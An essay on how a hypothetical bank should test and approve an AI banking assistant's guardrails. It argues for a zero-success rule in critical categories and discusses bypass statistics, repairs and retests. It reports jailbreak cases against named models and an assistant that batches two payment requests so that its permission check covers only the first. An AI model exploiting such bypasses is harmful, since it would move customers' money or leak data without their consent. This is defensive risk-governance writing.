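If a customer follows the assistant's advice to put their life savings into one risky fund and the fund collapses, the harm is severe and the bank may be unable to reverse it. But most bypasses in this category would recommend an ordinary fund, and few are likely to ruin anyone. The customer also has to buy the fund through a separate service, which at the invented bank displays a risk warning. The bank's decision to leave the category off the list is defensible because ruin is unlikely and the warning will stop some customers, though not all.

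That decision would be wrong if the assistant could itself buy the fund. The bank could also split the category and treat advice to borrow money to invest as critical, since one such reply is much more likely to ruin someone.

A leak of another customer's data should count as a bypass in a critical category, even if it looks harmless. Suppose the assistant reveals only the branch where a customer opened an account. That could show which town she lives in, which matters if she is hiding from a violent former partner. The guardrail also failed to check who owned the record, so it might release a balance next time. Before testing, the bank can exclude some fields, such as the payee's name, which it already shows to anyone setting up a payment.

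A category can be critical for one use and not for another. If the bank gives its staff a tool that drafts payment instructions, a wrong draft moves no money until an employee checks and enters it. Payments without confirmation would not be a critical category here, provided that the employee really checks each draft, which someone approving 300 an hour probably doesn't. If the engineers later let the tool send payments directly, the bank should reclassify the category as critical before the change goes live, even if the model is the same.

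### Who sets the list, and when

The people who want to launch a system should not decide which failures would block the launch. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but the companies that sell the systems cannot (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*). In the 1963 sampling standard, the acceptable quality level (AQL) is set by the contract or by a designated "responsible authority".

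At the invented bank, the board's risk committee sets the list of critical categories after hearing from the fraud, legal, privacy and complaints teams. The complaints team is consulted because customers would suffer the harm but have no seat on the committee. The engineers and the head of digital banking can argue for changes but have no vote. The model risk committee doesn't set the list because it signs the approval and could avoid the zero-success rule by removing categories. The validators advise on whether they can test each category but don't write the list, because they also confirm the bypasses and doing both would give them too much power.

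The board's committee has to finish the list of critical categories before testing begins, so that nobody can choose the categories to fit the results. The test plan also depends on the list. If a category became critical only after a light test had found no bypasses, the validators would lack the specialist campaigns that should support that result.

Manufacturers also assign the classes in advance. GD-OTS marks them on drawings, specifications and control plans, and anything without a class gets an AQL of 1.5, which is stricter than the AQL for minor defects. The military specification *MIL-DTL-18714F (OS)*, however, treats unmarked requirements as minor.

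A bank should be wary of a lenient default, because testers may find harms that nobody foresaw. For example, a tester might get the assistant to close a stranger's account, which fits none of the invented bank's five categories. Under that bank's rule, approval waits until the board's committee has classified the new harm. The committee then classifies a failure after someone has found it, but it is filling a gap and cannot use the rule to weaken an existing category.

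### A list that is too long

Committees tend to add critical categories because nobody wants to have voted against one that later causes a scandal. Suppose the invented bank declared 15 categories critical, and a platform it would otherwise accept had a 10% chance of a confirmed bypass in each. If bypasses in different categories were independent, the chance of at least one would be 79%, compared with 27% for three categories.

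The testing would also take too much specialist time. The bank's plan allows six specialist days to test payments through uploaded files. At that rate, the 13 combinations of critical category and route marked for full testing need 78 days. Testing fifteen categories fully on all five routes would need 450. The validators would probably have to spend less time on each category, including those where a failure could kill someone or empty an account.

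A vague definition of "critical" can add categories to the list that nobody decided to include. A recital in an EU amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, warns that the AI Act's unclear definition of a "safety component" could make the high-risk class wider than the risks justify. The bank can check its list by asking the committee, for each category, whether it would delay the launch for a month over one confirmed bypass. If the members hesitate, they should take the category off the list and set a limit on its bypass rate instead.

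Merging categories would shorten the list, but it would also group serious failures with minor ones. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes how the market and regulators once treated all AAA-rated debt as low-risk, whether it was sound corporate debt or a complex security built from mortgages. A single "payment errors" category would similarly combine unauthorised transfers with late reminders, and the bank would be too lax about the first or too strict about the second.

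### Reclassifying a failure after it is found

The invented bank's fixed test found one payment bypass in 500 attempts. Suppose that payment was for a very small bill, and the engineers propose a new, non-critical category for small payments. The permission check doesn't depend on the amount, though, so the same flaw could have let through a large payment, and a thief could also make many small ones.

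Some manufacturers don't allow exceptions for critical defects. *01000 SQ NGTC 101* (2024), a set of quality requirements for suppliers, bars a material review board from accepting them. Such a board normally decides whether a company can use, repair or scrap a product that fails its specification. The supplier can still fix the cause of the defect.

The hypothetical bank follows the same principle. Anyone may propose a looser classification, but the change applies only to a later release, after the board's committee has considered it with no launch waiting on the decision. The engineers can still correct factual errors, for example by showing that the customer did confirm the payment.

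## Why one success in a critical category blocks approval

The invented bank's fixed test produced one unconfirmed payment in 500 attempts. Under the zero-success rule, the model risk committee must refuse approval, although the guardrail stopped the other 499. No law or theorem obliges the bank to adopt this rule. It is a policy choice, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. One harm of this kind is unacceptable, and good results elsewhere do not offset it.
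2. A reproduced bypass proves that people can get past the guardrail by means open to them.
3. People can repeat and share a method that works, so the bypass rate in the test does not cap the rate in real use.
4. Delaying the launch costs less than the harm.

If all four are true, the bank should repair the flaw before customers use the platform. A bank that rejects one of them may need a different rule.

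### Who has adopted or recommended the rule

A few published release procedures have a similar rule. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that an IT consulting firm uses to assess its clients' AI systems. The program has a fixed list of critical checks, including checks for leaked personal data and planted instructions. One failure blocks the whole version, even if someone has set that check to report problems without blocking. Consultants then review the block and make the final decision, whereas the invented bank's committee has no discretion.

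*SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for controlling high-impact generative AI, keeps a system offline if any blocking finding remains or if the estimated risk in any area exceeds its limit. Independent security and safety approvers must also sign the release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests slightly more lenient limits for safety-critical uses: near-zero tolerance for actions that violate permissions, and a cap of 0.1% on catastrophic events in high-risk test scenarios.

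None of these three comes from a bank or a bank supervisor. Zeloni and colleagues evaluated other parts of their program, but not whether the critical list prevents harm. The case for the rule therefore depends more on argument than on results.

### Good results elsewhere do not offset the harm

The 499 attacks that the guardrail stopped do not help a customer who misses a rent payment because the assistant sent the money elsewhere, so they should not be averaged with the one that succeeded.

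The premise that even one unconfirmed payment is "unacceptable" is more plausible if it means that the bank won't knowingly launch a service with a demonstrated flaw that engineers could fix. It can't mean that the bank would do anything to prevent such a payment, since banks keep operating even though staff occasionally send money to the wrong account and criminals defraud customers through existing apps. A carmaker likewise accepts that some of its cars will crash, but it shouldn't sell one with brakes it knows are faulty.

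A harder objection is that the assistant may still be safer than the service it would replace. Suppose staff on the bank's phone line make one unconfirmed payment in 5,000 calls, and the assistant would make one in 10,000 conversations. Refusing approval would then keep customers on the more dangerous service. If the bank knew both rates, this would be a good reason to launch. But a test of 500 attempts can't establish a rate of one in 10,000, and the assistant's rate could rise sharply once criminals learn how to exploit it.

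### One bypass proves possibility, not frequency

Suppose the validators send the successful payment input another 50 times, and money moves without confirmation four times. They have now reproduced the bypass. Kaur distinguishes two questions that such a result might answer: whether a failure is possible and how often it happens.

A reproduced bypass is strong evidence that the guardrail can fail. If the validators' procedure would report a false bypass only one time in 100, a reproduced bypass multiplies by 100 the odds that the guardrail can fail. A clean result hardly changes those odds, because the test would probably miss a rare failure.

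A single bypass is much weaker evidence of how often bypasses occur. If the 500 attempts were independent, one bypass would raise the odds of a true rate of 0.2% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only about 1.2. One failure can even be evidence of a lower rate. At a rate of 1%, testers would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly seven.

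Kaur calculates the point at which a single failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence about the rate. Let p be the higher of two possible rates, r × p the lower one and n the number of independent attempts. For small rates, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about e^(−np(1 − r)). One failure multiplies them by about (1/r) × e^(−np(1 − r)). The two results are equally strong, in opposite directions, when:

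p = ln(1/r) ÷ (2n(1 − r))

For 520 prompts and a lower rate half the higher one, this gives 0.133%. A clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure above that rate and weaker below it. But even when failures are very rare, one failure can at most double the odds of the higher rate in this comparison.

The bank's engineers could fairly use this calculation to argue that one bypass in 500 doesn't show a high failure rate. The zero-success rule would still block approval, because it applies whenever the failure is possible and the harm would be unacceptable.

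The bypass must also use a method available to a real attacker or customer. If a payment went through only because a tester switched off the permission check, it would not show that the platform is vulnerable in production. If the tester needed a detail from the design documents, the finding is weaker but still relevant, since a former employee might know it too. The invented bank's tester typed an ordinary message into the chat, which any customer could do.

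### A method that works can spread

A criminal would send only the one input in 100 that worked. If that input succeeds on 8% of tries, as the repeat test suggests, the chance of at least one success is about 57% in ten independent tries and 98% in 50.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, sent the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and the model complied 0.3% of the time. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that a single reused method raised this to as much as 99.4%. Testing only direct requests would have badly underestimated the risk. The model was tested without a bank's own filters and permission checks, which might stop the same method.

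A method developed for one system can also work on later ones. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public method made for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used such methods.

Blocking a method after criminals start using it may be too late, because a payment can leave an account in seconds. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ryt Bank, a Malaysian bank whose customers make payments by chatting with an assistant, aims to neutralise new attack patterns within hours of a report. This is good practice, but it works only after someone has noticed and reported the attack.

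A flaw that lets customers trick the assistant into paying from their own accounts still matters, although the engineers might also object that such a customer has robbed nobody. The same permission check has to stop payments that a fraudster requests through a doctored invoice or a payment reference, and a chat test doesn't show whether it can stop those. An honest customer might also trigger the flaw by accident, for example by asking how much a bill is and finding that the assistant has paid it.

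### When delay costs less than the harm

For the invented bank, a delay would do fairly little harm because customers can keep using the existing app. Chua and colleagues estimate that an ordinary bank transfer takes 30 to 45 seconds over five to eight screens. During a month's delay, customers would keep spending that time on each payment, and the bank would miss any savings on staff that the assistant might have brought.

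Kaur makes the comparison explicit with a loss ratio, L, which is the cost of launching an unsafe system divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. On average, launching costs less than waiting only if:

odds that the system is unsafe ≤ 1/L

Suppose an unnecessary month of delay would cost the bank $400,000, and criminals who exploited the flaw during that month would take $3.6 million. The theft would cost nine times as much as the delay, so the bank should launch only if the chance of such an attack is 10% or less. If the theft would cost 100 times as much, the limit would fall to about 1%.

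The answer depends on what "unsafe" means. If it means that someone can get a payment through without confirmation, the reproduced bypass makes that nearly certain, and Kaur's rule leads to refusal unless delay would be far worse than the harm. If it means that criminals will exploit the flaw before the engineers repair it, the chance could be 2% or 40%, and nobody can estimate it well before launch. The head of digital banking would have a strong incentive to choose the lower figure.

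Delay isn't always the safer choice. Suppose the new platform would replace an older assistant that has a worse payment flaw, and the bank can't switch the old one off without a replacement. Refusing approval would leave customers exposed to the worse flaw. The zero-success rule doesn't account for this because it is based only on test results from the new platform, so a bank in that position needs to compare the two systems before it applies the rule.

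### If every guardrail has a way past it

If every guardrail has a weakness, a platform can pass only because the testers stopped before they found it. Vassilev, who works at the US standards agency NIST, puts this objection in mathematical form in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which a journal published in May 2026. The paper contains a proof, but it does not prove what NIST said it did in a June news release, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

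The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n", where the prompt is one that a policy blocks. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, but only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of these prompts. A search program could then try every prompt and every proof until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt. The search program contains only the number n and some fixed instructions, so for large n its length is less than n. It would be a short program that outputs a prompt no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

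Vassilev's step from the theorem to guardrails is an argument by analogy, so it doesn't prove that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unverifiable statement in the proof is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that could print it. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that rejected every prompt would be useless, but it would be a finite rule that no prompt could evade.

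Experience supports a similar conclusion better than the theorem does. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that testers attacked Anthropic's defences for more than 1,700 hours in January 2026 and found no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many forbidden requests), but did find narrower ones.

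The zero-success rule can withstand this objection because it requires only that testers find no weaknesses with an amount of effort the bank fixed beforehand, not that the platform has none.

The objection also applies much less to some guardrails than to others. Vassilev argues that, in practice, human language gives attackers endless ways to disguise their intentions. But the invented bank's permission check looks for a record of the customer's confirmation, so an attacker's wording should not change the result. A payment bypass, or a bypass of the check on who owns an account, therefore points to a defect that engineers can find and remove.

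Encouragement of self-harm is harder to guard against, because every guardrail has to judge meaning. Skilled testers with enough time might get past every version the engineers build, so the rule could prevent the assistant from ever being approved. The bank could limit the assistant to a fixed message and a helpline whenever the subject comes up. If it wants a freer conversation, it should consider a different rule for specialist campaigns, such as requiring the guardrail to withstand a minimum number of hours of testing.

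Vassilev recommends continuous attack testing, frequent updates, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new weakness cost more than attackers can spend. The advice is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it, and it means the bank can't rely on passing a test once as its only protection.

### The incentive to test less

A zero-success rule rewards weak testing. If a platform's true bypass rate is 0.2%, it has an 82% chance of passing a test of 100 independent attempts but only a 2% chance of passing one of 2,000. A sponsor who wants approval therefore has a reason to argue for a short test. If two suppliers sell equally weak platforms, the one that tested less will probably have fewer bypasses on record.

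The main remedy is for someone other than the sponsor to set a minimum amount of testing before it begins. To keep the chance of passing a platform on which 0.2% of bypass attempts succeed below 5%, the bank would need about 1,500 independent attempts. Its own fixed test of 500 attempts would have passed such a platform 37% of the time. Kaur recommends that testers register their harm categories, the rates they want to detect, their sampling plan and their decision criteria before the launch decision.

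The bank also needs to withhold approval when a test is unfinished. In Zeloni and colleagues' program, missing evidence can lead to a manual review or a verdict that the system can't be evaluated, but never to approval. Without this rule, a validator who ran out of time to test uploaded files could leave those results blank, and the committee might read the blanks as zero successful bypasses.

Validators could meet the minimum number of attempts with 1,500 easy requests, so the bank also needs the planted faults described earlier to check that its testers can find real weaknesses. Validators who have reached the minimum also have little to gain from testing more, since further work can only turn a pass into a refusal. Tying their pay to the quality of their work, as the 2011 US guidance suggested, weakens the incentive to stop there.

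### The incentive to block more

The rule also gives engineers a reason to make guardrails too strict, because one bypass can stop a launch while a hundred wrong blocks may not. Developers of leading models already accept some wrong blocks in exchange for stricter guardrails. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on its strongest GPT-5.6 model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier safeguards. They also get in the way of some legitimate users, and OpenAI lets those users retry on a less capable model. CNAS reports that Anthropic made the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 cautious, knowing that they would sometimes stop harmless requests.

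The bank can prevent this by also limiting the over-blocking rate. Suppose the limit had been 5% of legitimate inputs in the self-harm category. The platform wrongly blocked 11 of 100, so it would have failed even with no bypasses, and a stricter filter would have made the result worse.

For some filters, no threshold will satisfy both conditions, so the engineers need a better filter or a narrower service. Permission checks rarely involve this trade-off, because a correct check can allow every confirmed payment and stop every unconfirmed one.

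### Three variations on the payment bypass

Suppose a tester asks the model for an unconfirmed payment and the model refuses to request it. The permission check never runs, so there is no payment bypass and the attempt doesn't block approval. But it doesn't show that the check works either. To test the check, validators should send payment requests directly to it instead of relying on the model to make them.

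In the self-harm category, the input filter is itself a guardrail, so the invented bank's rule blocks approval if a forbidden request gets past the filter, even if the model then refuses it. The model may not refuse next time. But the argument for blocking approval is weaker when the model refuses, because nobody would have received a harmful reply. Content filters miss so much that a bank applying the rule this strictly might never approve a chat assistant. Another bank could reasonably decide, before testing, that only a harmful reply blocks approval in this category. It would then have to test the model's refusals as thoroughly as the filter, and retest them after every model update.

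Suppose the permission check wrongly allowed the payment, but the tester then declined it when prompted on the customer's phone. Ryt Bank has a step like this. Chua and colleagues explain that its customers must approve, decline or edit each payment before it goes ahead, and that many payments above 250 ringgit need a second form of authentication. If the invented bank had such a step, its rule would still block the platform's approval, because the permission check failed.

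Blocking approval over one success would be too strict if the phone approval worked separately from the permission check and the validators had tested it thoroughly. The bank could then have named the phone approval as the guardrail the rule applies to. It has to choose before testing, or the sponsor could get any failed platform approved by pointing to a later control. The validators would also need to check that the phone shows the true payee and amount.

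Finally, suppose the payment happened once, but when the validators send the same input another 200 times, the permission check stops every payment. If the flaw occurs once in 500 tries, the validators would miss it in 200 repeats 67% of the time, so the failure to reproduce it is weak evidence that it has gone away.

If the validators do not reproduce the bypass, the decision depends on the quality of the original record. If the payment system shows that money moved and the log contains no confirmation, the validators have confirmed the bypass, and the committee should refuse approval. The engineers may also find that a confirmation from an earlier test was still active in the test account. In that case, the tester had either confirmed a payment after all or found a different flaw.

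A bypass that nobody can repeat is less useful to criminals, so the argument about sharing methods is much weaker. But a random failure can still harm honest customers. If they sent 10,000 such messages a month, a failure rate of one in 500 would mean about 20 unconfirmed payments.

### Other decision rules

A numerical tolerance allows some failures. Chua and colleagues report that Ryt Bank limits hallucinations (false or invented content) to 0.5% for transfers and bill payments and 2% for general questions. These limits do not apply to bypasses. The bank handles about 80,000 transactions a month, so if 0.5% of them contained a hallucination, customers and other checks would have to catch 400 a month. The bank can tolerate that rate only because customers must confirm each payment.

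*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) sets a looser limit for an internal marketing assistant, which must pass at least 95% of its safety tests. Maiorano calls this near-zero tolerance and leaves the remaining 5% for borderline queries. The invented bank's payment guardrail, at 99.8%, would easily meet that standard.

The verdict is less certain with a limit of 0.5%. The observed bypass rate of 0.2% is within the limit, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.9%, even if all the attempts were independent. With one bypass, validators would need about 950 independent attempts to bring the bound below 0.5%. Basing the tolerance on the upper bound therefore gives validators a reason to test more, which is an advantage over the zero-success rule. But this approach assumes the platform's bypass rate is stable, even though criminals can choose the inputs that work.

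A bank could instead require a minimum level of effort for a bypass. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. This measure suits filters that skilled attackers will eventually defeat. It is less suited to payments, because $14,000 is little to a criminal who could empty many accounts.

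A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, taking all its controls into account. For the payment bypass, the engineers might argue that the fraud system would hold most suspicious transfers and that a daily limit would cap the loss. A safety case is the most realistic of the alternatives, because customers use the whole platform, not just one guardrail. It also gives the people who want to launch the most room to argue. The committee would have to judge whether the controls fail independently, which a long document can make difficult.

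| Decision rule | Verdict on one payment bypass in 500 | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-success rule | Refuse | Severe harms with a flaw that engineers can repair | Weak tests are easier to pass |
| Numerical tolerance of 0.5% | Approve on the observed rate, refuse on the upper bound | Minor harms and ordinary users | Attackers choose what to send |
| Required effort | Refuse, because a prepared list was enough | Filters that experts can always defeat | Effort falls when people share methods |
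| Expected loss | Depends on the chance of an attack | Costs and chances that the bank can estimate | Optimistic estimates can change the verdict |
| Safety case | Depends on the later controls | Harms that require several steps | The committee must judge a complex argument |

The fictional bank has good reasons to prefer the zero-success rule for payments and customer data, where its engineers can build exact checks. In the self-harm category, the rule is reasonable for fixed tests, but setting a minimum effort needed for a bypass would be fairer for specialist campaigns. The bank already allows known weaknesses in investment advice and abusive language, and a numerical tolerance for these categories would make the committee's decisions more consistent.

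### Why AI developers release models with known weaknesses

Leading AI developers don't apply a zero-success rule to their own models. In April 2026, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

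OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that July. Citing the system card, the security company Penligent reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected that further testing would uncover similar ones. Under the invented bank's rule, the model would have had to wait until a full round of testing found nothing.

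In the system card, OpenAI defends the release by arguing that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along that chain. It says it continues to search for weaknesses after launch, and that it reproduces, mitigates and retests the ones people report. It also argues that broad access helps defenders, because its tests suggest that the model is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

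The argument about a chain of steps is in effect a safety case. It is plausible for a complex cyberattack, because one forbidden answer rarely makes one possible. However, Penligent reports that AISI's methods kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools. If one method bypasses the safeguards at every step, they provide much less protection than their number suggests.

In a statement about Fable 5 reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), Anthropic wrote that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible for any provider at present. The company therefore tried to make bypass methods either narrow or very expensive to develop, and to monitor use to detect them quickly.

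Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, researchers at Amazon and other companies reported a way past its safeguards. Anthropic described the method as narrow, but the US government did not accept that defence at first, and officials said a highly credible partner had reported the method. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell who was a foreign national. The department lifted the order on 30 June, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports.

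CNAS argues that governments should grade such findings before responding. It proposes four measures: how many kinds of request the method unlocks, whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain the method. The response could then range from a patch to a complete shutdown. Grading makes sense for a model that millions of people already use, because withdrawing it would disrupt their work. The invented bank has no such users before launch, and it can repair the flaw while customers keep paying their bills through the existing app.

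The developers' defence also fits the bank's critical categories poorly. An unconfirmed payment harms the customer as soon as the money leaves the account, and a reply that encourages self-harm can harm someone as soon as they read it. Neither harm requires an attacker to complete many further steps that other safeguards might interrupt.

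## What happens after approval is refused

The invented bank's committee has refused approval because of one unconfirmed payment. Customers keep paying their bills through the existing app while the bank reproduces the bypass, confirms its category, finds the cause, repairs it, retests the platform and then decides again.

### From the bypass to its cause

The validators have already reproduced the bypass in four of 50 further tries. They give the engineers the message, the logs and the version of every component. Unless the case is a clear failure, nobody will be able to tell later whether the repair worked. For this reason, *PatchBench* (2026), a test set for repairing language models by altering their internal calculations, includes only responses that give usable harmful help, not vague ones.

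The validators can confirm the category quickly because the board's risk committee set the list before testing. They only have to check that money moved and that the customer had not confirmed that payment.

Suppose the logs show that the message mentioned two bills but the customer had confirmed only one. The model usually sends such payment requests one at a time, and the permission check blocks the second. About 8% of the time, the model sends both together, and the check covers only the first.

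Knowing the cause makes the repair easier to test. If the validators had only the message, they would need 36 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears 8% of the time. With four successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be 3%, in which case they would need about 100 repeats. Knowing the cause, they can send a pair of payment requests straight to the permission check, which should fail every time before the repair and never afterwards.

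### Repairing one input or the kind of failure

The quickest repair would be a filter that blocks the tester's message. The engineers could also instruct the model to request payments one at a time, which would help with more messages, but only if the model followed the instruction. A better repair is to have the permission check require a separate confirmation for each payment, even when several arrive together.

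*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares narrow and broad repairs mathematically. Suppose N different attacks work, testers draw attacks at random from those N, and each repair stops only the attack they drew. When k attacks remain unrepaired, a draw finds one of them with probability k/N, so the next useful find takes N/k draws on average. Adding up these waits gives the expected number of draws needed to repair everything:

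N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For 100 attacks, this is about 519 draws. If the attacks fall into five equally common families and each repair stops a whole family, the formula uses 5 instead of 100 and gives about 11. Real testers don't draw attacks at random, and nobody knows how many attacks exist, but the gap is large enough to favour broad repairs.

Software engineers and the programs that help them often make repairs that are too narrow. *ContraFix* (2026) describes a program that repairs security flaws. On inspection, 77 of the program's patches were wrong even though they had passed a benchmark's checks. Of these, 44 were incomplete or stopped only the demonstrated attack, and 33 broke legitimate behaviour. One patch protected the function used in the demonstration but not other functions that changed the same data. The bank's engineers should check whether scheduled payments and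 automatic retries have the same flaw.

Attackers also adapt to repairs. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and defending software, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and then succeeded again. The 117 rounds are not independent trials because they came from continuing sessions. Most criminals also can't read a bank's code, as this attacker could read the defender's.

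Repairs to AI filters can carry over well to new variants of an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested five repair methods, giving them one successful example of each type of attack and using an AI model to generate many similar ones. The best method, retraining the input filter on these examples, cut attack success by 99.6% on average for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered variants. Filters that matched text patterns carried over less well to the variants. All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, though retraining did so only slightly. The models tested are now old, and a 93.6% fall leaves about one in 16 of the original successes, which is too many for a rule that allows none.

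Experience with a deployed guardrail shows the limits of this carry-over. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that the security company Sangfor updated its guardrail six times in 2026 to catch threats the guardrail had missed in customers' traffic. The first update dealt with harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 before and after that update.

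| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, from customer traffic | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Classical Chinese, from a published attack | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Requests for help with gambling | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 57.4 |

The repair worked against a published attack of the same kind that was not in the training data, but it did little against other kinds. The bank should therefore not expect one repair to make the rest of a category safer.

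Even a repair aimed at a known bypass method can leave gaps. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 returned after the June bypass with a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. An attacker who kept trying might still get through. The bank can repair its permission check completely, however, because the check only has to match payments with confirmations.

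### What the retest should include

The engineers need to see the failing message to repair the flaw, so it can no longer serve as a secret test. Rerunning it shows whether the known failure has gone, but a filter that blocked only that message would pass. The validators therefore need four sets of inputs:

- every input that has ever got through, to check that old flaws have not returned
- new inputs of the same kind, such as requests for several payments in other wordings, languages and routes
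- new inputs for the rest of the category
- legitimate inputs, including customers who confirm two payments and expect both to go through

OpenAI similarly retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The engineers should also attack their own repair before they hand it back. *P2Patch* (2026), a system that repairs known software flaws, does this automatically. Whenever its attacking program gets around a patch, later patches must block that bypass too. Separate tests, which the repair program never receives, then measure the final patch. These tests are necessary because the attacking program's search is limited and may miss a bypass. The bank's validators can keep their new inputs secret for the same reason.

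Specialists should know what the engineers changed so they can try to get around it. The validators should also rerun the fixed tests in all five categories, because a repair in one can weaken another. They must test the release that customers will receive, which the UK institute could not do for GPT-5.5.

### Repeated rounds

Every retest gives a weak platform another chance to pass by luck. A platform that lets through 0.5% of forbidden requests passes a test of 500 independent attempts about 8% of the time. If it gets three such rounds and the engineers repair nothing, the chance that it passes at least one is:

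1 − (1 − 0.0816)³ = about 22.5%

With ten rounds, the chance rises to 57%. Blocking only the inputs that got through hardly changes these figures if many others would also get through.

One remedy is to make each retest larger. If the second round has 1,000 attempts and the third has 2,000, the chance of passing at least one of the three rounds falls to about 9%. The bank could instead fix the number of rounds in advance and make them all larger. To keep the overall chance of passing below 5%, it would need 598 attempts for a single round, or 814 in each of three rounds.

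The bank can also limit retests to two, after which the engineers must redesign the failed control before they can submit the platform again. Renaming the project does not restart the count. A retest the sponsor stops early also counts, because otherwise the sponsor could cancel any retest that began badly. This limit may seem harsh on engineers who fixed the first flaw properly and then failed because of an unrelated one. The bank could allow them another retest, provided it is larger than the last.

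Finally, the committee should see the results of every round. Suppose testers bypass the guardrails twice in the first 500 attempts, three times in the next 500 and never in the last 500. If the engineers can't explain what they changed to stop the bypasses, the committee should treat the rounds as one test with five bypasses in 1,500 attempts. If they found and removed the cause, the earlier failures are much weaker evidence about the new release.

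### Launching with less than full approval

If the head of digital banking does not want to wait for a repair, the bank could remove payments from the assistant and launch the rest. Customers could ask the assistant about a bill but would pay it on the app's existing screen. This keeps the zero-success rule, because nobody can reach the flaw through the assistant. The engineers have to remove the assistant's access at the payment system, because telling the model not to make payments would leave that access in place. The validators then check that the payment system rejects the assistant's requests. The smaller platform still has to pass in the other critical categories.

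Letting only 200 volunteers use the assistant would limit the harm, but it would suspend the rule because the assistant could still move their money without confirmation. A $50 cap per payment would also suspend the rule, because a thief could make many small payments.

Narrower permissions are a harder case. If the assistant could move money only between a customer's own accounts, a thief would gain little, but an unconfirmed transfer could still leave too little in one account to pay the rent. The rule holds only if the board's committee excluded such transfers from the critical category when no launch was waiting on the decision.

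| Way forward | Can customers still reach the flaw? | Zero-success rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove payments | No | Kept |
| Allow only transfers between a customer's own accounts | Yes, with less harm | Kept only if the category already excluded them |
| Limit the launch to 200 volunteers | Yes | Suspended |
| Cap each payment at $50 | Yes | Suspended |
| Grant a time-limited exception | Yes | Suspended |

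A time-limited exception is the most open way to suspend the rule. The invented bank forbids exceptions in critical categories, but another bank might need one to replace an older system that has a worse flaw. A named executive other than the project's sponsor should sign the exception and accept responsibility for any losses. The document should describe the flaw, the largest loss the bank expects, the extra controls and an expiry date. Payments should switch off automatically on that date unless the platform has passed a retest, because repeated renewals would make the exception permanent.

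US guidance gives limited support for such exceptions. The 2026 model risk guidance accepts early use for an urgent business need, but only while validation is unfinished. It does not cover cases where a completed validation found a critical flaw, and it excludes generative AI. The Federal Reserve and OCC mention documentation as a way to track exceptions. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC's framework for examiners, a bank's internal reports may include control exceptions and incidents. Regular reports would show the board whether exceptions were becoming routine.

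### How long an approval lasts

An approval applies to the release the validators tested. KPMG, a consultancy, notes that the 2026 guidance dropped the expectation that banks review models at least once a year. A yearly review would be too slow for this platform anyway. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum for a Luna update dated 29 October. A bank that used Luna could therefore have needed a new test within weeks of its last one.

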